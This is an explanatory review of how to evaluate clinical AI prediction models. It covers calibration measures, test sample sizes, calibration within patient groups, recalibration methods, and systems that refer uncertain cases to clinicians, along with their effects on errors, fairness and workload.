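ECE depends on how predictions are binned. Suppose a model predicts a 12% risk for 100 patients and 18% for another 100, but the outcome occurs in 18% of the first group and 12% of the second. A single bin from 10% to 20% gives an ECE of 0 because the errors cancel, while splitting that bin at 15% gives 0.06. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) explains that adding bins doesn't solve this because narrower bins hide fewer errors but contain fewer patients, so chance has more influence. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), a study of a language model's stated confidence, moving from 10 to 20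 bins changed ECE by up to about 13%. The intensive-care study by Lechuga López and colleagues also found moderate changes, but for every number of bins used, ECE was substantially higher for patients who had a condition than for those who did not.

ECE is also too high on average in small samples. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 200 patients risks close to 20%, and an evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 20. Each bin should have about four events, but by chance some will have two and others six. ECE counts deviations in both directions as positive errors, so they don't cancel out, and the expected ECE is about 0.07 even though the true calibration error is 0. With 20,000 patients it would be about 0.007. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias in simulations based on image classifiers and found that it was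 worst for perfectly calibrated models. A developer who tests a good model on a small sample may therefore report an ECE that overstates its calibration error.

The table shows two further problems. It uses the same 1,000 patients as before, 800 with a true risk of 3% and 200 with a true risk of 30%, and assumes that outcomes match those risks exactly. Lower Brier scores (explained below) are better. Net benefit is calculated at a decision threshold of 10%.

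| Predictions for the two groups | O/E | ECE | Brier score | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 30% (correct) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| 8.4% for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 3% and 70% | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.097 | 0.044 |
| 13% and 30% | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.073 | −0.018 |
| 13% and 68% (fivefold odds) | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.103 | −0.018 |

The third and fourth models have the same ECE and the same O/E. The third model's errors affect only patients whom clinicians would treat anyway, so they change no decisions. The fourth model's errors move 800 low-risk patients above the treatment threshold, so everyone gets treated. ECE can't distinguish the two models because it does not depend on where on the risk scale the errors lie.

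The constant forecast in the second row is calibrated, so it gets a perfect ECE of 0, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also points out. A leaderboard that ranks clinical models by ECE alone could therefore put a useless one at the top.

### Alternatives to ECE

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It needs no bins, and the correct risks achieve the lowest possible score on average. It rewards discrimination as well as calibration, so it also penalises the constant forecast. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) reports both measures and relies on the Brier score when they conflict.

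A good Brier score doesn't show that a model is calibrated. The score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. A constant forecast at the event rate scores 0.25 if half the patients have the outcome and about 0.01 if 1% do. It also doesn't account for the clinical decision the model informs. In the table, the fourth model scores better than the third, even though only the fourth would harm patients.

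Adaptive ECE uses bins that each hold the same number of patients, which avoids nearly empty bins. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias with these bins than with bins of equal width. They also proposed a version that uses as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. Neither version shows which predicted probabilities are wrong.

Medical statisticians more often use the integrated calibration index (ICI), the average distance between patients' predicted risks and the smoothed calibration curve. For ADNEX it was 0.094, close to the ECE of 0.091. The ICI doesn't use bins, but it depends on the smoothing method and has the same upward bias. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives an example in which the average measured error is 0.025 at a point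 on the curve where the true error is 0.010, and 0.047 at a point where the true error is 0.045. The bias is largest where the true error is zero, and the measured error there averages about 0.8 standard errors.

Their most effective correction shrinks all the measured errors by a common factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus the expected bias reproduce the original measurement. *V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction to the predictions on some patients, then measures how much it helps on others. If the correction is poor, this method underestimates the calibration error, which may be more dangerous in a safety test than overestimating it.

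### What the STRATOS guidance recommends

The STRATOS group's 2025 guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, reviews 32 measures against two criteria. A measure should be "proper", meaning that no incorrect model can score better on average than the correct one. It should also either be purely statistical or weigh the harms of different mistakes correctly. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

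ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters. Van Calster and colleagues corrected its underestimated risks, which reduced the ICI from 0.094 to 0.014. But its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because the higher risk estimates put more women with benign tumours above the threshold. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have kept the miscalibrated version. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally, although the threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times worse. Net benefit, which uses the weighting implied by the threshold, barely changed (0.443 before and 0.444 after).

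The calibration plot is the only one of the four items on the group's essential list that directly concerns calibration. The 2024 version treats O/E, intercept, slope, ECE and ICI as acceptable but inessential. O/E, intercept and slope each describe only part of a model's calibration, while ECE and ICI don't show the direction of the error or which patients it affects. That version also wrongly classes ECE as strictly proper. Under a strictly proper measure, only the correct risks achieve the best expected score, but the constant forecast in the table also achieves the best expected ECE.

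The preference for a plot is sound, but a plot has no pass mark, so it is hard to make calibration a condition of deployment. A hospital could set one by requiring the curve's confidence band to stay within stated limits around the decision threshold, where errors change patients' care.

Readers would find no calibration plot in many published studies. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, could confirm calibration reporting in only 27 of 172 publications on AI for joint replacement.

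### How many patients a test needs

Older rules of thumb ask for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the number for each model. Their example is a new test of ISARIC 4C Deterioration, which predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will need breathing support or critical care, or die. They expect 43% of patients to deteriorate, and want a 95% confidence interval for O/E that is 0.22 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.056. Rearranging the variance formula for O/E gives the number of patients:

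n = (1 − 0.43) / (0.43 × 0.056²) ≈ 423

Estimating the calibration slope takes more patients. For an interval 0.3 wide, the test needs 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate. Estimating AUROC takes only 347, so a study just large enough to measure discrimination would be much too small to assess calibration. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) allows for uncertainty about how the model will perform, and gives 1,181 patients in a case where Riley's method gives 1,056.

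Riley and colleagues also simulated the calibration curves that different sample sizes would produce if the model were perfectly calibrated. With 949 patients, the observed frequencies differed between curves by 5 to 15 percentage points at most predicted risks. With 100 events, they differed by 20 to 25 points. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients narrowed the range only to 5 to 10 points, so Riley and colleagues think the larger sample would be hard to justify. Even a 5-point difference could matter at a risk threshold of 10%, so they ask that the curve be precise at least around the thresholds clinicians might use. Evaluators can repeat the simulation with their own model before collecting any data.

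Rare outcomes need far larger samples. For an outcome that affects 3% of patients, the formula gives about 10,300 patients for the same relative precision. A hospital could reasonably accept less precision, since an error of 0.3 percentage points in a 3% risk seldom changes a decision.

Testing on more patients can't remove every kind of uncertainty. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley consider how much results would vary if developers had built the model on a different sample of patients. In their case study, this variation accounted for 78% of the variance in the calibration slope and 12% of the variance in the Brier score. It matters for judging the method that produced the model. A hospital buying one finished model mainly needs to know how that model performs, and can rely on the ordinary confidence interval for that.

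### Calibration within groups of patients

A perfect overall curve can hide errors in particular groups. In the previous section's example, the groups of 120 and 80 patients have the same predicted risk of 30%, but their true risks are 46% and 6%, giving O/E ratios of 1.53 and 0.2. The malnutrition study repeats the calibration check by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance type, and adjusts its significance tests for the number of comparisons because some groups will look miscalibrated by chance.

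The upward bias of ECE and ICI makes a model's calibration look worse in small groups than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 20% risk, the measured error would average about 3 percentage points among 100 patients from a minority group and about 0.6 among 2,500 patients from the majority. A reader could easily mistake this difference for unfairness. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give this as a main reason for correcting the bias, and it is also a reason to report a confidence interval for each group.

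Multicalibration extends the requirement to a large collection of overlapping groups, such as women, people over 75, people with diabetes, and combinations of these. The usual algorithm searches for a group and a range of predicted risk in which the average prediction is off by more than a set tolerance, corrects those predictions, and repeats until it finds none. The result lies between moderate and strong calibration. The guarantee applies only to listed groups with enough patients. Twenty groups and ten risk ranges require 200 comparisons, and in a test on 949 patients many of these would involve only a handful of people.

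Some definitions of fairness ask instead for equal error rates, so that a model misses the same share of cases in each group and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy people. This generally conflicts with calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated in a group where a share μ of patients have the outcome, so that its average prediction is also μ. Let x be the average prediction for patients who have the outcome and y the average for those who don't. Then

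μx + (1 − μ)y = μ, and therefore μ/(1 − μ) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in two groups, μ must be the same too. So when the outcome is more common in one group, a model that is calibrated in both must have a different average prediction in each group for patients with the outcome, for patients without it, or for both. The only exception is a perfect model, with x = 1 and y = 0. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published this theorem in 2016.

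Error rates at a decision threshold usually differ for the same reason. In a second group of 1,000 patients, 500 might have a risk of 3% and 500 a risk of 30%. A model that predicts these risks correctly is calibrated in both groups. At a threshold of 10%, it finds 71% of cases in the first group and 91% in the second. It also flags 15% of patients without the disease in the first group and 42% in the second. Some distributions of risk can make these rates equal at one threshold, but calibration does not ensure this.

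To equalise the rates here, a hospital would have to treat some people in the first group whose risk is only 3%, or leave some in the second group untreated at a risk of 30%. Neither seems fairer to those patients if treatment has the same harms and benefits in both groups. Calibration within groups is therefore the better requirement for most treatment decisions, but it relies on accurate records. If doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group because those patients get fewer tests, a model calibrated to the recorded diagnoses will underestimate that group's risk.

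### Repairing a miscalibrated model

Evaluators can often repair miscalibration without rebuilding the model. The simplest method, an intercept update, adds the same amount to every patient's log odds. It corrects a general over- or underestimate, but not predictions that are too extreme. It completely repairs the fivefold model because that model's log odds are all too high by the same amount, 1.61.

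Platt scaling, or logistic recalibration, adjusts the slope as well as the intercept, so it corrects both problems. Van Calster and colleagues used it on ADNEX. The AUROC stayed at 0.911 because the method keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk.

Temperature scaling, a common method for neural networks, divides the log odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes predictions less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is Platt scaling without the intercept, so a prediction of 50% never changes. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct the fivefold model. A temperature of 0.54 would lower the 13% prediction to the correct 3%, but it would raise the 68% prediction to about 80% when it should be 30%.

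A model's temperature setting can greatly affect its calibration. Ebrahim tested TabICLv2, a neural network that predicts outcomes from tables of patient data and has a default temperature of 0.9. In simulations with 3,000 patients to learn from and an event rate of 10%, the model was close to weak calibration in only 8% to 13% of samples at the default temperature. Changing the temperature to 1.0 raised this to between 62% and 71%.

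Isotonic regression replaces the predictions with a series of steps that can only rise. It can correct an error of any shape as long as patients with higher predictions are at higher risk, but it easily fits chance patterns because it is so flexible. In Ebrahim's simulations, it was the worst of the methods when fitted to either 100 or 500 patients.

None of these repairs can give different risks to the two groups of 120 and 80 patients who share a predicted risk of 30%, because each repair gives the same new risk to everyone who had the same old one. Telling the groups apart requires a separate correction for each group, or a new model with a predictor that distinguishes them.

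Recalibration can also make a model's predictions worse. In one of Ebrahim's scenarios, Platt scaling on 100 patients more than doubled a model's average error, from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Even with 500 patients, it slightly worsened models trained on 3,000 people from the same population. It helped most when the event rate had changed. In data from a large stroke trial, 80% of patients in the development group had died or become dependent, compared with 55% in the test group. Platt scaling on 500 patients from the test group reduced the integrated calibration index (ICI) from 0.20–0.22 to 0.014–0.023. Ebrahim recommends recalibrating only when the population differs or the original development sample was small, and using at least 500 local patients.

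A recalibrated model must be tested on patients other than those used to recalibrate it. Platt scaling uses the intercept and slope that best fit the recalibration data, so on those data the model always has an O/E of 1, a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1, however badly it performs on new patients. The recalibrated ADNEX has exactly these values because Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated and assessed it on the same 894 women to illustrate the measures. The figures therefore don't show how well the recalibration would work elsewhere.

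Choosing between recalibration methods also requires data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models for chronic kidney disease, fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on one set of patients, compared them on a second, and picked the version with the lowest ECE there. That ECE is probably slightly too low, because the chosen version may have scored best partly by chance. The study's third set of patients, from a different source, is therefore a fairer test. A poor measure may also lead to the wrong choice. When Roelofs and colleagues compared recalibration methods for ten image classifiers, ordinary ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for only three classifiers, while their adaptive version of ECE did so for seven.

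A hospital planning to recalibrate the covid-19 model should therefore plan from the start for 1,449 patients, with 500 to recalibrate the model and 949 to test it. It will need more if it wants to compare several recalibrated versions before the final test.

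## Measuring performance when uncertain cases go to a clinician

Even a well-calibrated model makes uncertain predictions for some patients, and a selective system refers those patients to a clinician. Its developers use labelled cases to set the uncertainty score above which the system refers a patient. The score may be entropy or one minus the probability of the model's most probable answer.

Suppose a system makes 50 errors when it answers all of 1,000 cases, and its developers try stricter and stricter limits:

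| Answer rate | Cases answered | Errors | Errors as a share of answered cases | Errors as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

### Curves and their summaries

A graph of the error rate on answered cases against the answer rate shows the results for every possible limit, so a developer can't report only the most flattering one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this curve with an ideal one. A perfect uncertainty score would rank all 950 correct answers ahead of the 50 wrong ones, so the system would make no errors until its answer rate passed 95%. The distance between the two curves is the "selective classification gap". In the table, it is 1 percentage point at an answer rate of 60%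 and 2.5 points at 80%.

To compare many methods, researchers usually reduce the curve to one number, most often the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate on answered cases over all answer rates. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If 1,000 cases are ranked from most to least confident, an error on the first adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th, because it greatly raises the error rate when few cases are answered. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages errors as a share of all cases, as in the last column of the table, so an error on the first case counts only twice as much as one on the 500th. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching to AUGRC substantially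 changed the ranking of the scores on five.

Some papers report a different AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measures only how confidence ranks the answers, so a model with 300 errors in 1,000 cases can score as well as a model with 50.

None of these numbers includes the clinician's mistakes. AURC leaves the referred cases out, and AUGRC counts them as correct. On either measure, a system with a good uncertainty score looks best when it refers almost every case.

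The mix of answered cases also changes as the answer rate falls. The first sepsis model gave 100 patients a risk of 10% and another 100 a risk of 40%. Referring the second group cut its error rate from 25% to 10%, but the share of answered cases with sepsis also fell from 25% to 10%. The model predicted "no sepsis" for every case it answered, so a rule that always predicts "no sepsis" would show the same improvement. AUROC among the answered cases drops from 0.70 to 0.5 because they all have the same predicted risk, even though the model hasn't changed. Evaluators should therefore report how common the disease is among the answered cases, and how many of all the patients with the disease the system wrongly cleared.

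### Correct probabilities and correct order

At a given answer rate, the system chooses which patients to refer only by how the uncertainty score ranks the cases, so a recalibration that preserves this ranking can't change who is referred. In the example, the 600 most confident cases and their 6 errors stay the same however much calibration improves.

Recalibration matters when the cutoff for answering is a stated probability. If an overconfident system answers whenever its confidence exceeds 95%, recalibrating it might lower the share of cases it answers from 80% to 60%. The system then operates at a different point on the same curve.

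The rule also applies to confidence, not predicted risk. The sepsis model that doubled every risk gave its two groups risks of 20% and 80%. These predictions are equally confident, so no confidence limit could separate the groups. Halving the risks to 10% and 40% keeps the patients in the same order of risk but makes the prediction for the 40% group less confident, so the system can now refer that group alone.

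Temperature scaling keeps cases in the same order of confidence when there are two possible answers, but not always when there are more. Suppose a model gives one patient 80%, 10% and 10% for three diagnoses, and another patient 70%, 30% and close to 0%. At a temperature of 2, the highest probabilities become 59% and 60%, so the model is now more confident about the second patient. Rabanser and Papernot describe such effects as real but small. They advise against histogram binning, which gives every case in a bin the same confidence, because the system then has to choose more or less at random which of those cases to send to a clinician.

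They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object, with three neural networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but left the gap largely unchanged. A deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately trained networks, narrowed the gap most. They summarised the gap with a version of AURC that, according to Traub and colleagues, still partly reflects accuracy. This doesn't weaken the result for temperature scaling, which never changes the model's preferred answer, but some of the ensemble's advantage may come from higher accuracy.

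Rabanser and Papernot identify five causes of the gap between a model's accuracy and the ideal curve, and poor ordering is only one. The others are outcomes that the data can't predict, a model too simple for the task, chance variation in a small test, and a last group that includes incomplete training and distribution shift. The sepsis model illustrates the effect of unpredictable outcomes. At an answer rate of 50%, its accuracy is 90%, while the ideal is 100%. If the risk in the low-risk group really is 10%, closing that gap would require new information about the patients.

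To find out whether the ordering could be better, developers can train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts these errors better than the first model's confidence does, the ordering can be improved. Rabanser and Papernot connect this check to multicalibration, because when a model is calibrated within enough groups of patients, a second model can't predict its errors much better than its confidence already does.

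*Selective calibration*

An earlier proposal brought calibration and referral together. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, considered a model that estimates a person's risk of developing lung cancer within six years of a scan. For someone with a true risk of 30%, the answer "no cancer" will probably be right, but the radiologist needs the 30%. A system that answers only the clear cases also helps least where radiologists most want help. Fisch and colleagues wanted a system to withhold a probability when that probability was unreliable, even if it was close to 0 or 1, and to show a reliable 30%. They called a system selectively calibrated if

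Pr(outcome | predicted risk = p, case answered) = p

for every risk p that it reports. Their method trains a separate network to choose the cases, using deliberately distorted copies of the training data so that it learns to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Across image-classification and lung cancer tasks, it reduced a summary of calibration error over all answer rates by 18% to 25% compared with simpler methods such as selecting by confidence.

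If a model is calibrated and refers cases using only its predicted risk, the cases it answers stay calibrated. They may not if a different score determines which cases are referred. In the example from earlier sections, 200 patients all have a predicted risk of 30%, but 120 have a true risk of 46% and 80 have a true risk of 6%. If the selector refers the 80, the system reports a 30% risk to clinicians for the remaining 120, whose true risk is 46%. Evaluators should therefore draw a separate calibration curve for the answered cases.

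### Groups for whom referral makes things worse

Referring uncertain cases to a clinician can lower the overall error rate but raise it for some groups of patients. Suppose a model makes errors on 45 of 900 patients in a majority group and 30 of 100 in a minority group. It refers 200 majority patients, including 36 it got wrong, and 50 minority patients, including 10 it got wrong. Among the cases it still answers, the error rate falls from 7.5% to 3.9% overall and from 5% to 1.3% in the majority group. In the minority group it rises from 30% to 40%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong about those patients.

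Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. One of their five datasets contained 156,848 chest X-rays, which models checked for fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who matter most because they may not have been diagnosed yet. In all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the models answered fewer cases. For the worst-off group in the X-ray data, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. In a language task, answering half as many cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group and from 77% to 95% for the next one, widening the gap between them from 12 to 20 percentage points.

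Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over patients without regard to group. The real models did worse than the hypothetical ones for the worst-off group. Training the models to be about equally accurate in every group before any cases were referred largely solved the problem, but this training requires group labels.

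Their groups depend partly on the true diagnosis, so a hospital can identify "fluid but no tube" patients only once the diagnosis is known, too late to give them a separate limit. It could set separate limits by age or sex. A more recent medical paper, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (2025), uses prediction sets to compare a skin-lesion model's uncertainty between demographic groups. This comparison can show which groups the model is less certain about, but not whether referral narrows or widens the difference in errors between them. To determine that, evaluators need each group's answer rate and error rate at the limit the hospital will use.

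### Reliability targets and the grey zone

An overall error rate treats a false alarm and a missed cancer alike. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes SA-ROC, a method that sets a separate target for each. The first is a minimum positive predictive value (PPV), the share of patients the system rules in who have the disease. The second is a minimum negative predictive value (NPV), the share of patients it rules out who don't. The method uses the test data to find the lowest score above which the PPV target holds and the highest score below which the NPV target holds. The system acts alone outside these limits, and clinicians review everyone in the "grey zone" between them.

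Kim and colleagues measure the size of the grey zone as

grey zone area = FPR at the lower limit × (1 − TPR at the upper limit)

where FPR is the share of healthy patients who score above the lower limit and TPR is the share of patients with the disease who score above the upper one. If half of the healthy patients score above the lower limit and 60% of those with the disease score above the upper one, the area is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. This isn't the share of patients that clinicians will have to review, which also depends on how common the disease is. For planning staff, the plain percentage of patients in the grey zone, which Kim and colleagues also calculate, is more useful.

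They applied the method to two mammography systems that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, using 1,000 screening mammograms from 400 women with cancer and 600 without. The first system had the higher AUROC (0.928 against 0.882), but with both targets at 100%, it could rule out cancer in only 167 women, while the second could do so in 290. The difference was 123 women (95% interval 87 to 150). A hospital that wanted to clear as many normal scans as possible without missing a cancer would have chosen the wrong system if it had relied on AUROC.

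That comparison depends on very few patients. An NPV target of 100% sets the lower limit at the score of the lowest-scoring woman with cancer, so one unusual tumour can determine how many scans the system may clear. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that limits this close to 100% may be unstable, and that resampling the same data may not fully reveal the instability. Setting a limit and measuring its performance on the same cases also overstates that performance. A later section covers bounds that account for this.

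Whether a system meets the targets depends heavily on how common the disease is. In this dataset, 40% of the women had cancer. If only 6 in 1,000 did, a system that cleared everybody would have an NPV of 99.4% and pass a 99% target while missing every cancer. The paper's simulations vary the prevalence from 1% to 40%, but they reuse the same 1,000 mammograms.

An NPV target also applies to the zone as a whole, not to each patient in it. Suppose a system rules out 900 people with a 1% risk and 100 people with a 41% risk. It misses 50 cases among 1,000, so its NPV is 95%, and it could label all of them safe under a 95% target. Evaluators can prevent this by also checking the observed risk just below the limit, which a calibration curve shows.

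### Counting the clinician's errors

In the opening example, the AI system answers 600 cases with 6 errors and refers 400 to clinicians. It would have made 44 errors on those 400, an error rate of 11%, for a total of 50. If clinicians at one hospital err on 8% of the referred cases, they make 32 errors and the total falls to 38. If clinicians at another hospital err on 12%, they make 48 errors and the total rises to 54. The AI system's curve is the same at both hospitals, but referral reduces errors only where clinicians err on fewer than 11% of the cases they receive.

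A clinician's usual error rate doesn't settle this, because cases that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Suppose the clinicians in the better hospital would make 57 errors if they read all 1,000 cases, with more of them among the cases the model is unsure about:

| Answer rate | AI errors | Clinicians' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 22 | 42 |
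| 60% | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| 40% | 2 | 41 | 43 |
| 0% | 0 | 57 | 57 |

The total has a minimum, which AURC and AUGRC can't show. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues recommend this joint curve as the main way to judge a selective system. They plotted it for ovarian tumours, using 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. About 14 of 66 doctors assessed each examination.

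With a suitable limit, every joint system did better than the doctors or the model alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) was about 4% higher than for either alone, and doctors read only a quarter of the cases. On familiar data, the best answer rate was 95% for a temperature-scaled model and 60% for another. The systems needed more help from doctors at new hospitals or with new machines, so a limit set at one hospital may be wrong at the next. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the comparison uses the best answer rate on the test data, which a hospital wouldn't know in advance.

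If most of the 38 errors in the example were missed cancers and most of the 50 were false alarms, the hospital could be worse off with referral. The hospital can account for this by calculating net benefit based on the patients whom the AI system and the clinicians together would treat.

A team also has to do better than both of its members. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings in which AI assisted clinicians. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it, but worse than the AI model alone. Comparing only the assisted and unassisted clinicians would have made all six look like successes. The same could happen at the hospital whose team makes 54 errors. If its clinicians make 75 errors on their own and the AI system alone makes 50, the team does better than the clinicians but worse than the AI.

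Measuring all three takes time because someone has to read the same cases again without help. Khosravi and Huo suggest repeating only a random sample of cases under each alternative, with more repeats where the result is hard to predict or the comparison is close. Each repeated case then gets a weight to account for similar cases that weren't repeated. In their tests, this method worked best when one of the two comparisons was clearly harder to settle than the other. It could do worse than simpler sampling when both were about equally hard.

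### Learning when to defer

Deferring cases above an uncertainty limit takes no account of whether the clinician would do better. Learned deferral estimates this from clinicians' past decisions. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, which works with a finished diagnostic model and needs only its confidence scores. Using the model's scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses for a set of past patients, CoDoC estimates how the scores are distributed for each combination of opinion and diagnosis. It then calculates, for every score, whether the model or the clinician is likely to do better, given a chosen balance between sensitivity and specificity, and defers where the clinician has the advantage. CoDoC smooths the distributions because few patients have the disease. Without smoothing, many different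 deferral limits would fit a small dataset equally well, and some would work badly on new patients.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In England two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC chose which cases to defer to this process, specificity was 96.9%, against 96.1% for the human readers alone, and sensitivity was about the same (68.3% and 67.6%). That is about eight fewer false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. CoDoC also reduced human readings by 1.4 per case. For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on the confidence scores could have helped significantly with the other two.

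A smaller test gave a less encouraging result for ordinary deferral, in which a system learns to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. Accuracy was 92.0% for the AI alone, 91.9% for radiologists alone and 92.3% for radiologists with AI. Ordinary deferral reached only 92.0%. When the system could also defer to a radiologist who saw the AI's output, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and radiologists read 38% of the cases.

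A version given only the finding to check for, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. The gain therefore seems to come from learning who is better at each finding, which a hospital could look up in a simple table, and not from recognising uncertain images. The result also depends on pooling up to ten radiologists into one artificial reader, because each had read a different selection of images. An individual radiologist may have different strengths. Two larger datasets gave similar results, but Sun and colleagues had to simulate the AI system and the assisted radiologists in them.

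### What clinicians do with the information

All the deferral tests above use readings that doctors had already made, so none of those doctors were told that the AI system was unsure about a case. A doctor who reads only referred cases will see more difficult images than before and may become more careful or more tired. Kim and colleagues raise a similar concern about the grey zone and call for prospective studies with users.

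Studies in which clinicians do see AI output suggest that they often use it badly. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model had a higher AUROC than 78% of them, but seeing its output didn't make them more accurate on average, because they gave it too little weight. They gained most when they were unsure and the model was confident, and did worse when the model was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing its output only when they are unsure.

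Other clinicians rely on AI too much. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that participants made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a support system suggested the right answer and 40.0% of the time when it suggested the wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the system on, whether or not it was right. The system showed a label without a measure of certainty, which its developers plan to add. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a condition of the oesophagus, some examiners changed a correct decision after wrong AI advice. In those cases, they were less confident and the AI's assessments were often unstable. A warning might have helped, but the study didn't test one.

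Showing probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In *Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology*, clinicians diagnosed the cause of bleeding in the brain with and without a model's probabilities for each possible cause. With the probabilities, their average accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.3%, but the share of cavernous malformations (clusters of abnormal blood vessels) they recognised fell from 65.5% to 46.4%. An evaluation that reported only average accuracy would have missed this drop. Because the clinicians had no AI help in the comparison condition, the study can't separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of seeing which diagnosis the model rated most likely.

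*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, offers some support for showing clinicians how certain the AI is. Eleven of the studies reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's reliability, and the features that influenced this included signals of certainty, good explanations and feedback on performance. Three of those eleven still found some over-reliance or a related bias.

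There is less evidence on how clinicians use prediction sets, and most of it is theoretical. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that even an ideal decision maker has no single best way to use one. A set that contains "normal" and "cancer" with 90% coverage doesn't show whether the chance of cancer is 2% or 60%, so it can't be compared with a decision threshold the way a calibrated probability can. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with the labels that several experts had given the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably included the true class but often added classes that the experts considered unlikely, which may be distracting.

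A hospital can't assume that correct probabilities or well-chosen referrals will produce better decisions. It can test this directly by giving clinicians the cases with the display they will have in practice. The cases need to include enough of the AI system's errors to measure whether clinicians follow it when it is wrong.

### Workload

The answer rate overstates the time a hospital saves, because the referred cases usually take longer than average. If the 400 referred cases in the example take one and a half times as long as an average case, the clinicians' work falls by 40%, not 60%.

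Most published workload reductions come from simulations. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that a system for staging liver disease needed 74% to 92% fewer assessments by radiologists. In *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening*, the best of four ways of dividing liver cancer screening between AI and radiologists cut the workload by 54.5% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. The reduction can also depend on how large a drop in performance the evaluators accept. *Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* tested referring prostate scans to a clinician when the AI was uncertain, and found reductions of 20% at one centre and 10% at another if specificity was allowed to fall by up to 10 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points,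 neither result was statistically significant.

Using AI can also move work to another part of the process. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* found that replacing the second human reader with AI halved the number of human readings at two centres. But the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a human second reader did, so the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. The study estimates that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Even so, a centre with few senior staff to arbitrate might be unable to handle the extra cases.

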